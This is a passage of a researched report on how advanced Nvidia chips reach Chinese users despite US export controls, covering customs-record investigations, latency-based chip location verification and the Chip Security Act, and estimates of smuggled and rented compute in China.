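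The 50 shipments are also less of a pattern than they might seem. Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, received most of them, and Profit New traded $8.7 million worth of chips, 65% of the total value, on a single day in March 2025. The other shipments were worth roughly $100,000 each. Tom's Hardware suggests that Profit New was hurrying to get ahead of new controls in April, but those controls covered the weaker H20. The chips in the C4ADS data were already restricted, so the new rule gave buyers little reason to rush.

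*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 in total. Etron Vietnam sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s in July and October 2024 to ELB, one of the two companies that C4ADS later named, so the two investigations may have counted some of the same shipments. All Eyes on Wagner linked both Etron Vietnam and ELB to Suzhou Etron, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. If the links are right, the seller and buyer belonged to the same group and could have declared almost any price.

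The Malaysian entries from early 2025 name United Despatch Agent, a logistics firm, as the exporter. It probably acted for someone else, and the actual supplier is unknown. One consignment, flown to a company in Chengdu on Malaysia Airlines, was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's range for gamers and the H100 is a data-centre chip. All Eyes on Wagner suspected an attempt to disguise H100s, but a clerk's mistake is at least as likely, because someone hiding an H100 would be unlikely to write "H100" on the form. The group's suggestion that a Huawei computing centre could benefit is even weaker, because it is based on the buyer's address in Chengdu's high-tech zone.

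Some of these shipments may have gone to Vietnam for testing. Chips often go through several rounds of testing before they reach a customer, and Vietnam has testing plants, so a trip there from Taiwan need not be an attempt to evade the controls. Testing is a weaker explanation for the onward leg to Hong Kong, because US controls treat Hong Kong as part of China and an A100 needs a licence to go there whether or not it has been tested.

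Tom's Hardware also reports that some high-value entries were missing the weight, insurance cost or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values. These irregularities are reasons to ask for the original documents, but they could equally come from a careless broker or from a data firm that lost fields while converting the files.

Data firms openly sell shipment records for India and Vietnam, and Malaysian records are also available, but Singapore and Taiwan are missing from the main lists. A study built on such data will find routes through the countries that the data covers. The C4ADS shipments are therefore evidence that these routes exist, but not that they are the most important ones.

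### Hidden chips and lawful trade

The most common reason for an undercount is that "server" is a legitimate description of a box with $200,000 worth of accelerators in it, so an importer can declare it truthfully without mentioning the chips. Other importers make false declarations. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that on 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had allegedly been declared as electronic components. Customs valued them at 49.5 million ringgit, about $12.1 million, or $403,000 per server. If they had left the country, a search of the export records for servers would have missed them. A search for components with a very high value per unit might have found them, if the exporter had declared the true value.

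When a shipper declares the true value of a shipment but misdescribes its contents, the weight can help expose the false description. A GB300 rack weighs over 1,500 kilograms, and Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each of its similar GB200 racks, which comes to about $2,000 per kilogram. Very little other equipment described as "storage" or "metal cabinets" is worth that much per kilogram.

Goods can also pass through a free zone, an area that customs treats as outside the country when charging duty. Depending on the country, a container that stops there on its way elsewhere may need only a short transit document. An analyst who buys import declarations might then see the server leave Taiwan for Malaysia but find no record of its arrival, or see a Malaysian export with no matching import, even if nobody hid anything.

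Matching two shipments is hard even when both are on record. In 2024 C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that also sent "similar server hardware" to Beijing. The customs entries lack serial numbers, so they don't show whether the company sent the same machines or older ones from its own stock.

WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese corporate networks, studied Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller that had offered 80 B300 servers in Malaysia to Russian customers. According to TechRadar, records from the data firm 52WMB showed that Runli had shipped servers and semiconductors to Russia, but did not name the processors' manufacturer. WireScreen therefore could not confirm that any restricted Nvidia chip had gone there.

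Analysts can also mistake lawful trade for smuggling. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, but any that reached China through a Southeast Asian assembler would look much like smuggled ones in a customs database. From 2026 on, an analyst who finds an expensive server entering China has to rule out a licence before calling it diversion.

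Using the wrong total can mislead readers more than any of these problems. Tom's Hardware described Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports as hardware "migrating to China", but C4ADS had said only that Megaspeed imported that much. The shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China were worth about 0.3% of that amount.

Addresses in company accounts also don't reliably show where chips are used. In November 2025 Nvidia began to sort its revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing address. According to IBTimes UK, the change attributed another $7.9 billion of 2024 billings to Chinese customers, though the chips themselves had not moved. Nvidia warned that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the delivery address may all be in different countries.

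### A container module in the records

Container modules would be easier to track than loose servers in one respect, because a 40-foot module normally has to travel by sea. Its bill of lading would list a container number and gross weight, and port records would show when it arrived. It would be harder to find out whether the module contained chips.

An importer might declare an empty module as a prefabricated building or list its equipment under separate codes, and customs authorities may disagree about which is right. Adding 95 eight-chip H100 servers, enough to reach the 12 million TPP threshold, would raise the value of the goods by about $23 million. At roughly 130 kilograms per server, it would also add about 12 tonnes, spread over two containers. An honest importer would declare the servers, probably under the code for computers, and their value alone would make the entry stand out.

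Newer racks would be harder to detect from shipping weights. Three GB300 racks provide about 13 million TPP and weigh around 4.5 tonnes. A false declaration could attribute that weight to heavier cooling equipment, and an analyst who did not know the module's empty weight would have nothing to compare it with. Customs officers could check by scanning the container or opening its doors.

A module from ZTE or Huawei would almost certainly leave China without Nvidia's best chips, since the maker would first have to smuggle them into the country. The servers would more likely arrive separately, by air from Taiwan or the United States, perhaps weeks later and in another company's name. Customs records would then show a cheap module and an expensive shipment of servers, linked only by the site address, and many declarations give only the address of the importer's office. An investigator can still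 use the record of an empty module to find where someone is preparing power and cooling for servers, and which operator's air shipments to check next, though the empty module is not itself a sign of wrongdoing.

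## What internet routing records and signal delays can show

A developer in China who uses chips abroad has to reach them over a network, so a data centre that is hard to find in customs records may still appear in the public records that internet operators use to direct traffic. These records identify companies and their networks, but they contain little information about buildings and none about chips. Timing a signal to a machine and back gives better evidence of where the machine is. Nvidia has software that can report a chip's location, and Congress is close to passing a bill that could make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

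### Addresses, networks and routes

Machines on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. Five regional registries distribute the addresses in blocks and publish the name of each block's holder. APNIC serves Asia and the Pacific, RIPE NCC serves Europe and the Middle East, and AFRINIC serves Africa. The other two cover North America and Latin America.

The registries also issue numbers to autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a network, or group of networks, under one operator that announces its internet addresses under its own number. Operators make these announcements through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network sends its neighbours the addresses they can reach through it. Each network that passes an announcement on adds its own number to the front, so the announcement lists the networks along the route, with the one that started it at the end.

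Two public projects, RouteViews at the University of Oregon and RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service, collect routing announcements and keep them for years. Anyone can look up which network announced a block of addresses on a given day and which larger networks, known as upstreams, carried its traffic. Announcements contain no street addresses or traffic volumes. Researchers often look up locations in PeeringDB, a free database in which operators list the buildings and exchange points where they connect to other networks. Operators write their own entries, so they can leave a site out.

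Hetzner, a German company that rents out servers, is an example of a lawful operator that is easy to follow:

| Public source | What it shows about Hetzner |
|---|---|
| RIPE NCC's registry | Hetzner Online GmbH, of Gunzenhausen in Bavaria, holds autonomous system number 24940 and address blocks such as 88.198.0.0/16, which has 65,536 addresses |
| BGP announcements | Upstream networks such as Arelion and Core-Backbone connect it to the rest of the internet |
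| PeeringDB | It exchanges traffic with other networks at DE-CIX in Frankfurt, among other places |
| Its own website | It has data centres in Nuremberg, Falkenstein and Helsinki, and also offers servers in the United States and Singapore |

Routing records and signal delays don't show which chips Hetzner owns. It rents out some servers with Nvidia graphics chips, but their addresses look the same as those of servers that host web shops. Most of its tenants don't appear in the registry, and the records don't show what they run. Even measuring the traffic in and out of a building would reveal little about a training job, because most of the job's traffic stays inside the building.

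Smaller operators can be missing from the registry altogether. If a company uses addresses that belong to its landlord or internet provider, the registry may list only that owner. INF Tech, for example, rents racks in Jakarta that belong to Indosat. Indosat has tens of millions of mobile customers, so a few more addresses in its network would not stand out.

### African addresses outside Africa

The registry that issued an IP address is a poor guide to where the machine using it is. Hetzner's servers in Singapore, for instance, use addresses from the European registry, and nobody objects. A much larger case of addresses being used outside their registry's region led to years of litigation.

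Between 2013 and 2016, AFRINIC gave about 6.2 million internet addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles and run by Lu Heng, a businessman based in Hong Kong. Many were leased out and used outside Africa. AFRINIC decided that the company had broken its agreement and moved to take the addresses back. Cloud Innovation replied that the agreement did not confine it to Africa, and sued in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based. In 2021 a court there temporarily froze AFRINIC's bank accounts.

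Whoever is right about the contract, an investigator who looked up one of these addresses could find a Seychelles company and an African registry even though the server was in Asia or America. BGP records might suggest the server's country if the upstream provider was small and local, but not if it was a large carrier with cables on several continents.

### From networks to buildings

Researchers have had some success using such records to locate equipment. In *Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility* (2015), Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues tried to identify the building in which two networks connect. They used PeeringDB and operators' websites to list the buildings where each network had equipment. They then ran traceroutes, which list the routers a message passes through, from more than 8,500 measurement servers. The results let them rule out buildings, often until only one remained.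 When operators checked the inferences about their own equipment, nearly nine in ten were correct.

That accuracy is impressive, but the method locates the building where networks meet, and a cluster could be many kilometres away at the other end of a private fibre. The method also depends on operators declaring their locations. A company trying to hide a site would leave it out of PeeringDB, so the method would be less accurate for the sites that matter most here.

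Routing records have not exposed a hidden AI data centre in any well-known case. Bloomberg found the restricted rack in Shanghai through a loan filing and a serial number, and the evidence about OBON and Maginfra came mostly from customs and company records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists open-source information and satellite images among the less robust supplements to other checks, such as monitoring devices and whistleblowers.

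Routing records are more useful for following up a lead. If Megaspeed had its own IP addresses at the campus where it lost its lease, the records might show when those addresses disappeared or moved to another upstream provider. That could help date the removal of the servers, but it would not prove where the servers went, because an operator can announce the same addresses from new machines.

### How far away can a machine be?

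Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the machine that replied is within about 1,000 kilometres:

Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds shows only that the machine is within 1,000 kilometres, in any direction. The machine is usually much closer, because cables rarely follow a straight line and every router on the way adds a delay. If the connection is slow, even a machine in the next street can take 10 milliseconds to reply.

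That may be enough for export controls. Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, and a signal through fibre would take about 19 milliseconds to get there and back. If a reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur 10 milliseconds after the request, it therefore can't have come from Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The same delay would not rule out China for a server in Bangkok, because the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 830 kilometres away. For a server in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the border, the reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule out China.

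A slow reply is much harder to interpret. Forty milliseconds is enough time for a signal to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai and back, but a congested connection within Malaysia could take just as long. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on verifying chip locations, identifies congestion as a source of false alarms. Congestion comes and goes and can only lengthen the delay, so the checker can reduce false alarms by sending a hundred messages and keeping the fastest reply.

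With several servers at known locations, called landmarks, the checker can draw a circle around each and look for the machine where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes using this older technique for AI chips. In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), Gueye and colleagues got a median error of under 25 kilometres for machines in Western Europe and under 100 kilometres in the United States, partly by learning how delay related to distance on real connections. This gives a better estimate than the physical limit does, but it no longer guarantees that the machine is inside the circles.

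Published accuracy figures for locating chips are in the same range. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and concludes that the checks would almost always identify the right country. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Checks with either accuracy could tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but could not reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where many of the region's data centres are.

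### Making the chip itself reply

Another weakness of timing an ordinary internet address is that the machine that replies may not be the one that does the work. A computer in Malaysia could answer and pass everything on to China. Proposals for AI chips would deal with this by storing a secret key in each chip. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the number with its key, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

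*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found timing to be the most promising of the methods it compared. GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The checks would be cheap by industry standards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They assume 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. Indosat paid about $12.5 million for four of its 32 racks.

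Estimates of the time needed differ more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years and call the method relatively imprecise. Researchers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

Someone could try to deceive the system by attacking the network, the landmarks or the chip. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private lines could make a chip seem closer than it is. This works best against a checker who relies on typical internet delays, since no line can beat the speed of light. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fibre, so a strict checker would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

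Stolen keys would be a more serious problem. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could put it in another machine near the landmark, and the replies would be both fast and correctly signed. To address this, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would still need to work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

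A chip in a crate cannot respond to a timing check, so these checks would have done little to settle whether Megaspeed's missing Blackwells were in warehouses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests for such cases. An official would pick a serial number, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A company whose chips were in Shanghai would struggle to meet the deadline.

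### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had built location software by December 2025, when Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional update that could show which country a chip was in. The company then launched Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for monitoring large numbers of chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia.

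The tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It cannot do this for Hopper chips, including the H100s and H200s that appear in many of the smuggling cases.

On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle" for honest customers but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped them get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

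Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips; Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained what will happen to operators that refuse. It is also unclear how the tool will locate chips during an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses signal delays, but TecnoAndroid writes that Nvidia has not specified the method.

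The operator installs the program, so a front company could agree to the condition and then never switch the servers on. The condition would be more effective if Nvidia refused further orders until the chips from the previous order had reported their locations. It would not affect rentals like INF Tech's, because a chip in Jakarta reports the same location whoever is using it.

### The Chip Security Act

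The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement rather than a company's policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a matching bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A 2025 text filed with the House Rules Committee would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export.

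The bill has since become more flexible. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that did not require location tracking, by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule.

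Under that text, signal timing is one option among several. The department could instead accept periodic audits at the customer's site, or statements from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. It could set different requirements for different regions and customers, and waive them if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. This might be the most useful power in the bill, because inspectors would know which serial numbers to look for.

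Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports her point, since prosecutors allege that the defendants had time to fill warehouses with dummy servers.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence package. This was the last approval that congressional leaders needed. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

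### Security, privacy and reliability

In March 2026 SIA, the chipmakers' trade association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible, though it is much easier to make software that honest customers install than software that smugglers cannot defeat.

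Security specialists worry about adding a new way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it in 1994, and hardly anyone adopted it. The comparison is somewhat strained, because Clipper gave access to people's messages, while a timing check needs only a signature and a clock. But badly written firmware could still create a weakness in some of the world's most valuable computers.

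The June version of the bill says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, but that clause does not ban either one. Supporters therefore overstate the text when they reply that the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches, as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does.

The privacy objection depends on how much the checks collect. They reveal a chip's identity and rough location to a landmark, but nothing about the data or the model. ITI, a technology industry group, was more concerned about a version of the bill that mentioned "workload verification methods", according to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It feared that foreign customers would avoid American chips if the US government might learn what they were running. The June text's section on future improvements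 does not use that phrase, but it lets the department study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

Foster wants to go further than the current bill, which would help the government find a diverted chip but would not let it switch the chip off. He told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a licence for operating advanced chips, which each chip would have to verify before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The licence might make a smuggled chip useless, but it would also give foreign customers a much stronger reason to fear that Washington could shut down their data centres.

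## How much compute China gets through smuggling and rental

Location checks on chips are rare, so nobody can count the controlled accelerators in China directly. Analysts instead combine evidence from court cases, news reports and company filings, then make assumptions about what those sources miss. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and roughly what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time. Most estimates of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad add about a million H100-equivalents, but they are based on thinner evidence.

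### Counting chips as they leave

Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first was to add up twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips went missing or were diverted. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up 89% of the H100-equivalents.

Epoch discounts these allegations. It assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips it counts as missing from Megaspeed did. The middle of each range gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents from Super Micro and about 55,000 from Megaspeed, and the other ten cases add 30,000. Because Epoch assumes that reports of this kind are about 80% accurate, it counts only 80% of the sum, or about 153,000.

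The last step allows for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

Smuggled compute = credible alleged compute ÷ share of smuggling detected

| Share detected | All 282,000 taken at face value | 153,000 after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many thousands of times and records the spread of results. Its median for this method was about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate gives nearly the same range, as the right-hand column shows, so most of the uncertainty comes from having to guess that rate.

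Epoch bases its median detection rate for chip smuggling, about 25%, on estimates for other offences, such as tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It thinks chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

The figure could be too high or too low. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing also limit what BIS can investigate inside China. These constraints suggest a low detection rate. But a scheme worth billions of dollars is hard to hide, so the undetected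 schemes may be mostly small. In that case, investigators may have found a large share of the smuggled chips even if they missed most of the smugglers.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch's second method starts with the sellers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can talk to them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

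Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends of these ranges gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch also assumed that these sellers handle about 82% of the trade, and scaled up the result to include companies that arrange their own imports. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

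The two results are close, but they are not independent, because five of the smaller cases appear in both lists. The $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times traced on the Chinese market in spring 2025 may also include some of the Super Micro servers.

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated values, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging narrows the range, so the combined interval starts at 290,000, above the lower bound of either estimate. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates err for different reasons, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Epoch's statement that the total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000 is also too strong, since its own diversion estimate allows for 180,000.

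### Why chip counts and H100-equivalents diverge

Grunewald and Fist's estimate covers only 2024. Their median was about 140,000 smuggled chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, their median forecast for 2024 had been 12,500.

Their evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been offering the same chips. One Chinese start-up founder independently guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. The median estimate was that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

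ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. Its total was 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch's comparison of the three gives these medians:

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
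| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

Epoch's count of smuggled chips for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure in H100-equivalents is 54% higher because it assumes a more powerful mix of chips. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Financial Times had reported that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the Chinese market, which supports Epoch's assumption.

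Converting chips to H100-equivalents also understates how useful some of them are for running finished models. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet it considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. For that work, the conversion therefore overstates how important smuggled chips are relative to legal imports.

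The similarity of the three groups' figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch took its main assumptions about Chinese sellers from the same CNAS paper. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Rented compute

Epoch reasonably left rentals out because it was measuring chips that had physically entered China in breach of US rules. Estimating how much computing power Chinese developers can use means adding smuggled and rented chips together, though the sum may count some chips twice. For example, if the missing Megaspeed chips were running in Malaysia for a Chinese customer, they would belong in the rental total, not in Epoch's.

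ChinaTalk calls rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". Lawful deals produce no indictments, and the chips never cross the Chinese border, so there are no Chinese import records or dealers to count. An operator can also give the same chips to a different customer next month. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, argued that even a modest share could already be adding more than 60% to China's AI computing power.

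ChinaTalk estimated a range for the compute in each known cluster, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The multiplier serves the same purpose as Epoch's detection rate and has just as little evidence behind it. The median estimate was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The most widely quoted estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, the institute estimated that rented chips supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22%. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which reported on the study in October 2026, puts the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. That works out to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents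 rented and 1 million smuggled.

The smuggled figure would fit Epoch's median if about 350,000 more H100-equivalents arrived during 2026, fewer than Epoch's 480,000 for 2025. But Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the institute's earlier work on smuggling assumed smugglers would take 4% of the chips American companies planned to make in 2026, or 276,000. Unlike a count of cases, an estimate based on a percentage of production rises whenever Nvidia makes more chips, even if smugglers can't get more of them.

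Other estimates of the rented share range from a fifth to more than a third. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes about 30% from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cut its own figure to roughly a fifth. The amounts differ much less than the percentages:

| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | China's total | Rented share |
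|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | About 1.1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% |

The rented share fell mainly because the estimated total grew. Part of that growth is real, because the later estimates include chips that China acquired during 2026. The rest comes from differences in what analysts count. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought, for AI use, more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Counting these cards lowers the rented share even if the amount of rented compute stays the same.

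Rentals also contribute more to training the most advanced models than their share of all computing power suggests, because that training needs large clusters. In ChinaTalk's November model, the rented share rises to a third when only clusters of more than 2,000 chips are counted. The delay in reaching foreign clusters does not prevent Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training, because the traffic that has to be fast stays inside the data centre. ChinaTalk had doubted in April that such training was possible, because of that delay.

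By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch data, capacity at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold 94% of the tracked overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants. Analysts can observe the buildings, but they often have to identify the tenants from indirect signs. For example, DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance.

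### The projection for 2027

Before the United States restricted rentals in November 2026, the Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to nearly double in 2027, to 8.8 million H100-equivalents. It expected rented compute to grow faster, from about 1 million at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, or about a third of the total.

SemiAnalysis expected slower growth, with the big Chinese cloud companies doubling their overseas leasing by 2029. But it measured leases in gigawatts, and each new generation of chips does more computation per watt, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. Demand was high enough that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have added nearly as much compute as the whole rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The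 institute's projection is now best read as an estimate of what would have happened without the new rule.

### The case for a smaller number

Nvidia has mostly disputed particular allegations, such as the claim that Megaspeed's chips went to China. If Nvidia is right about Megaspeed, the estimate that assumes investigators have found 25% of the trade falls from about 610,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents. A stricter sceptic could also count only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, which would lower the estimate to about 190,000, or to 60,000 if investigators have found 80% of the trade.

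The second step is hard to defend, because the indictment says that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. Customs statistics also point to a larger trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the values Epoch's case list gives for the Super Micro and Megaspeed chips, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from servers with chips that China could lawfully buy, or from differences in how the two countries record goods. But this evidence does not depend on a detection rate, and it covers only one route.

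Sceptics have a stronger case when they question how useful the chips are. Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how much of this hardware works in large clusters. ChinaTalk's total also makes no allowance for chips that have burned out. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, but that these fall far short of its training needs.

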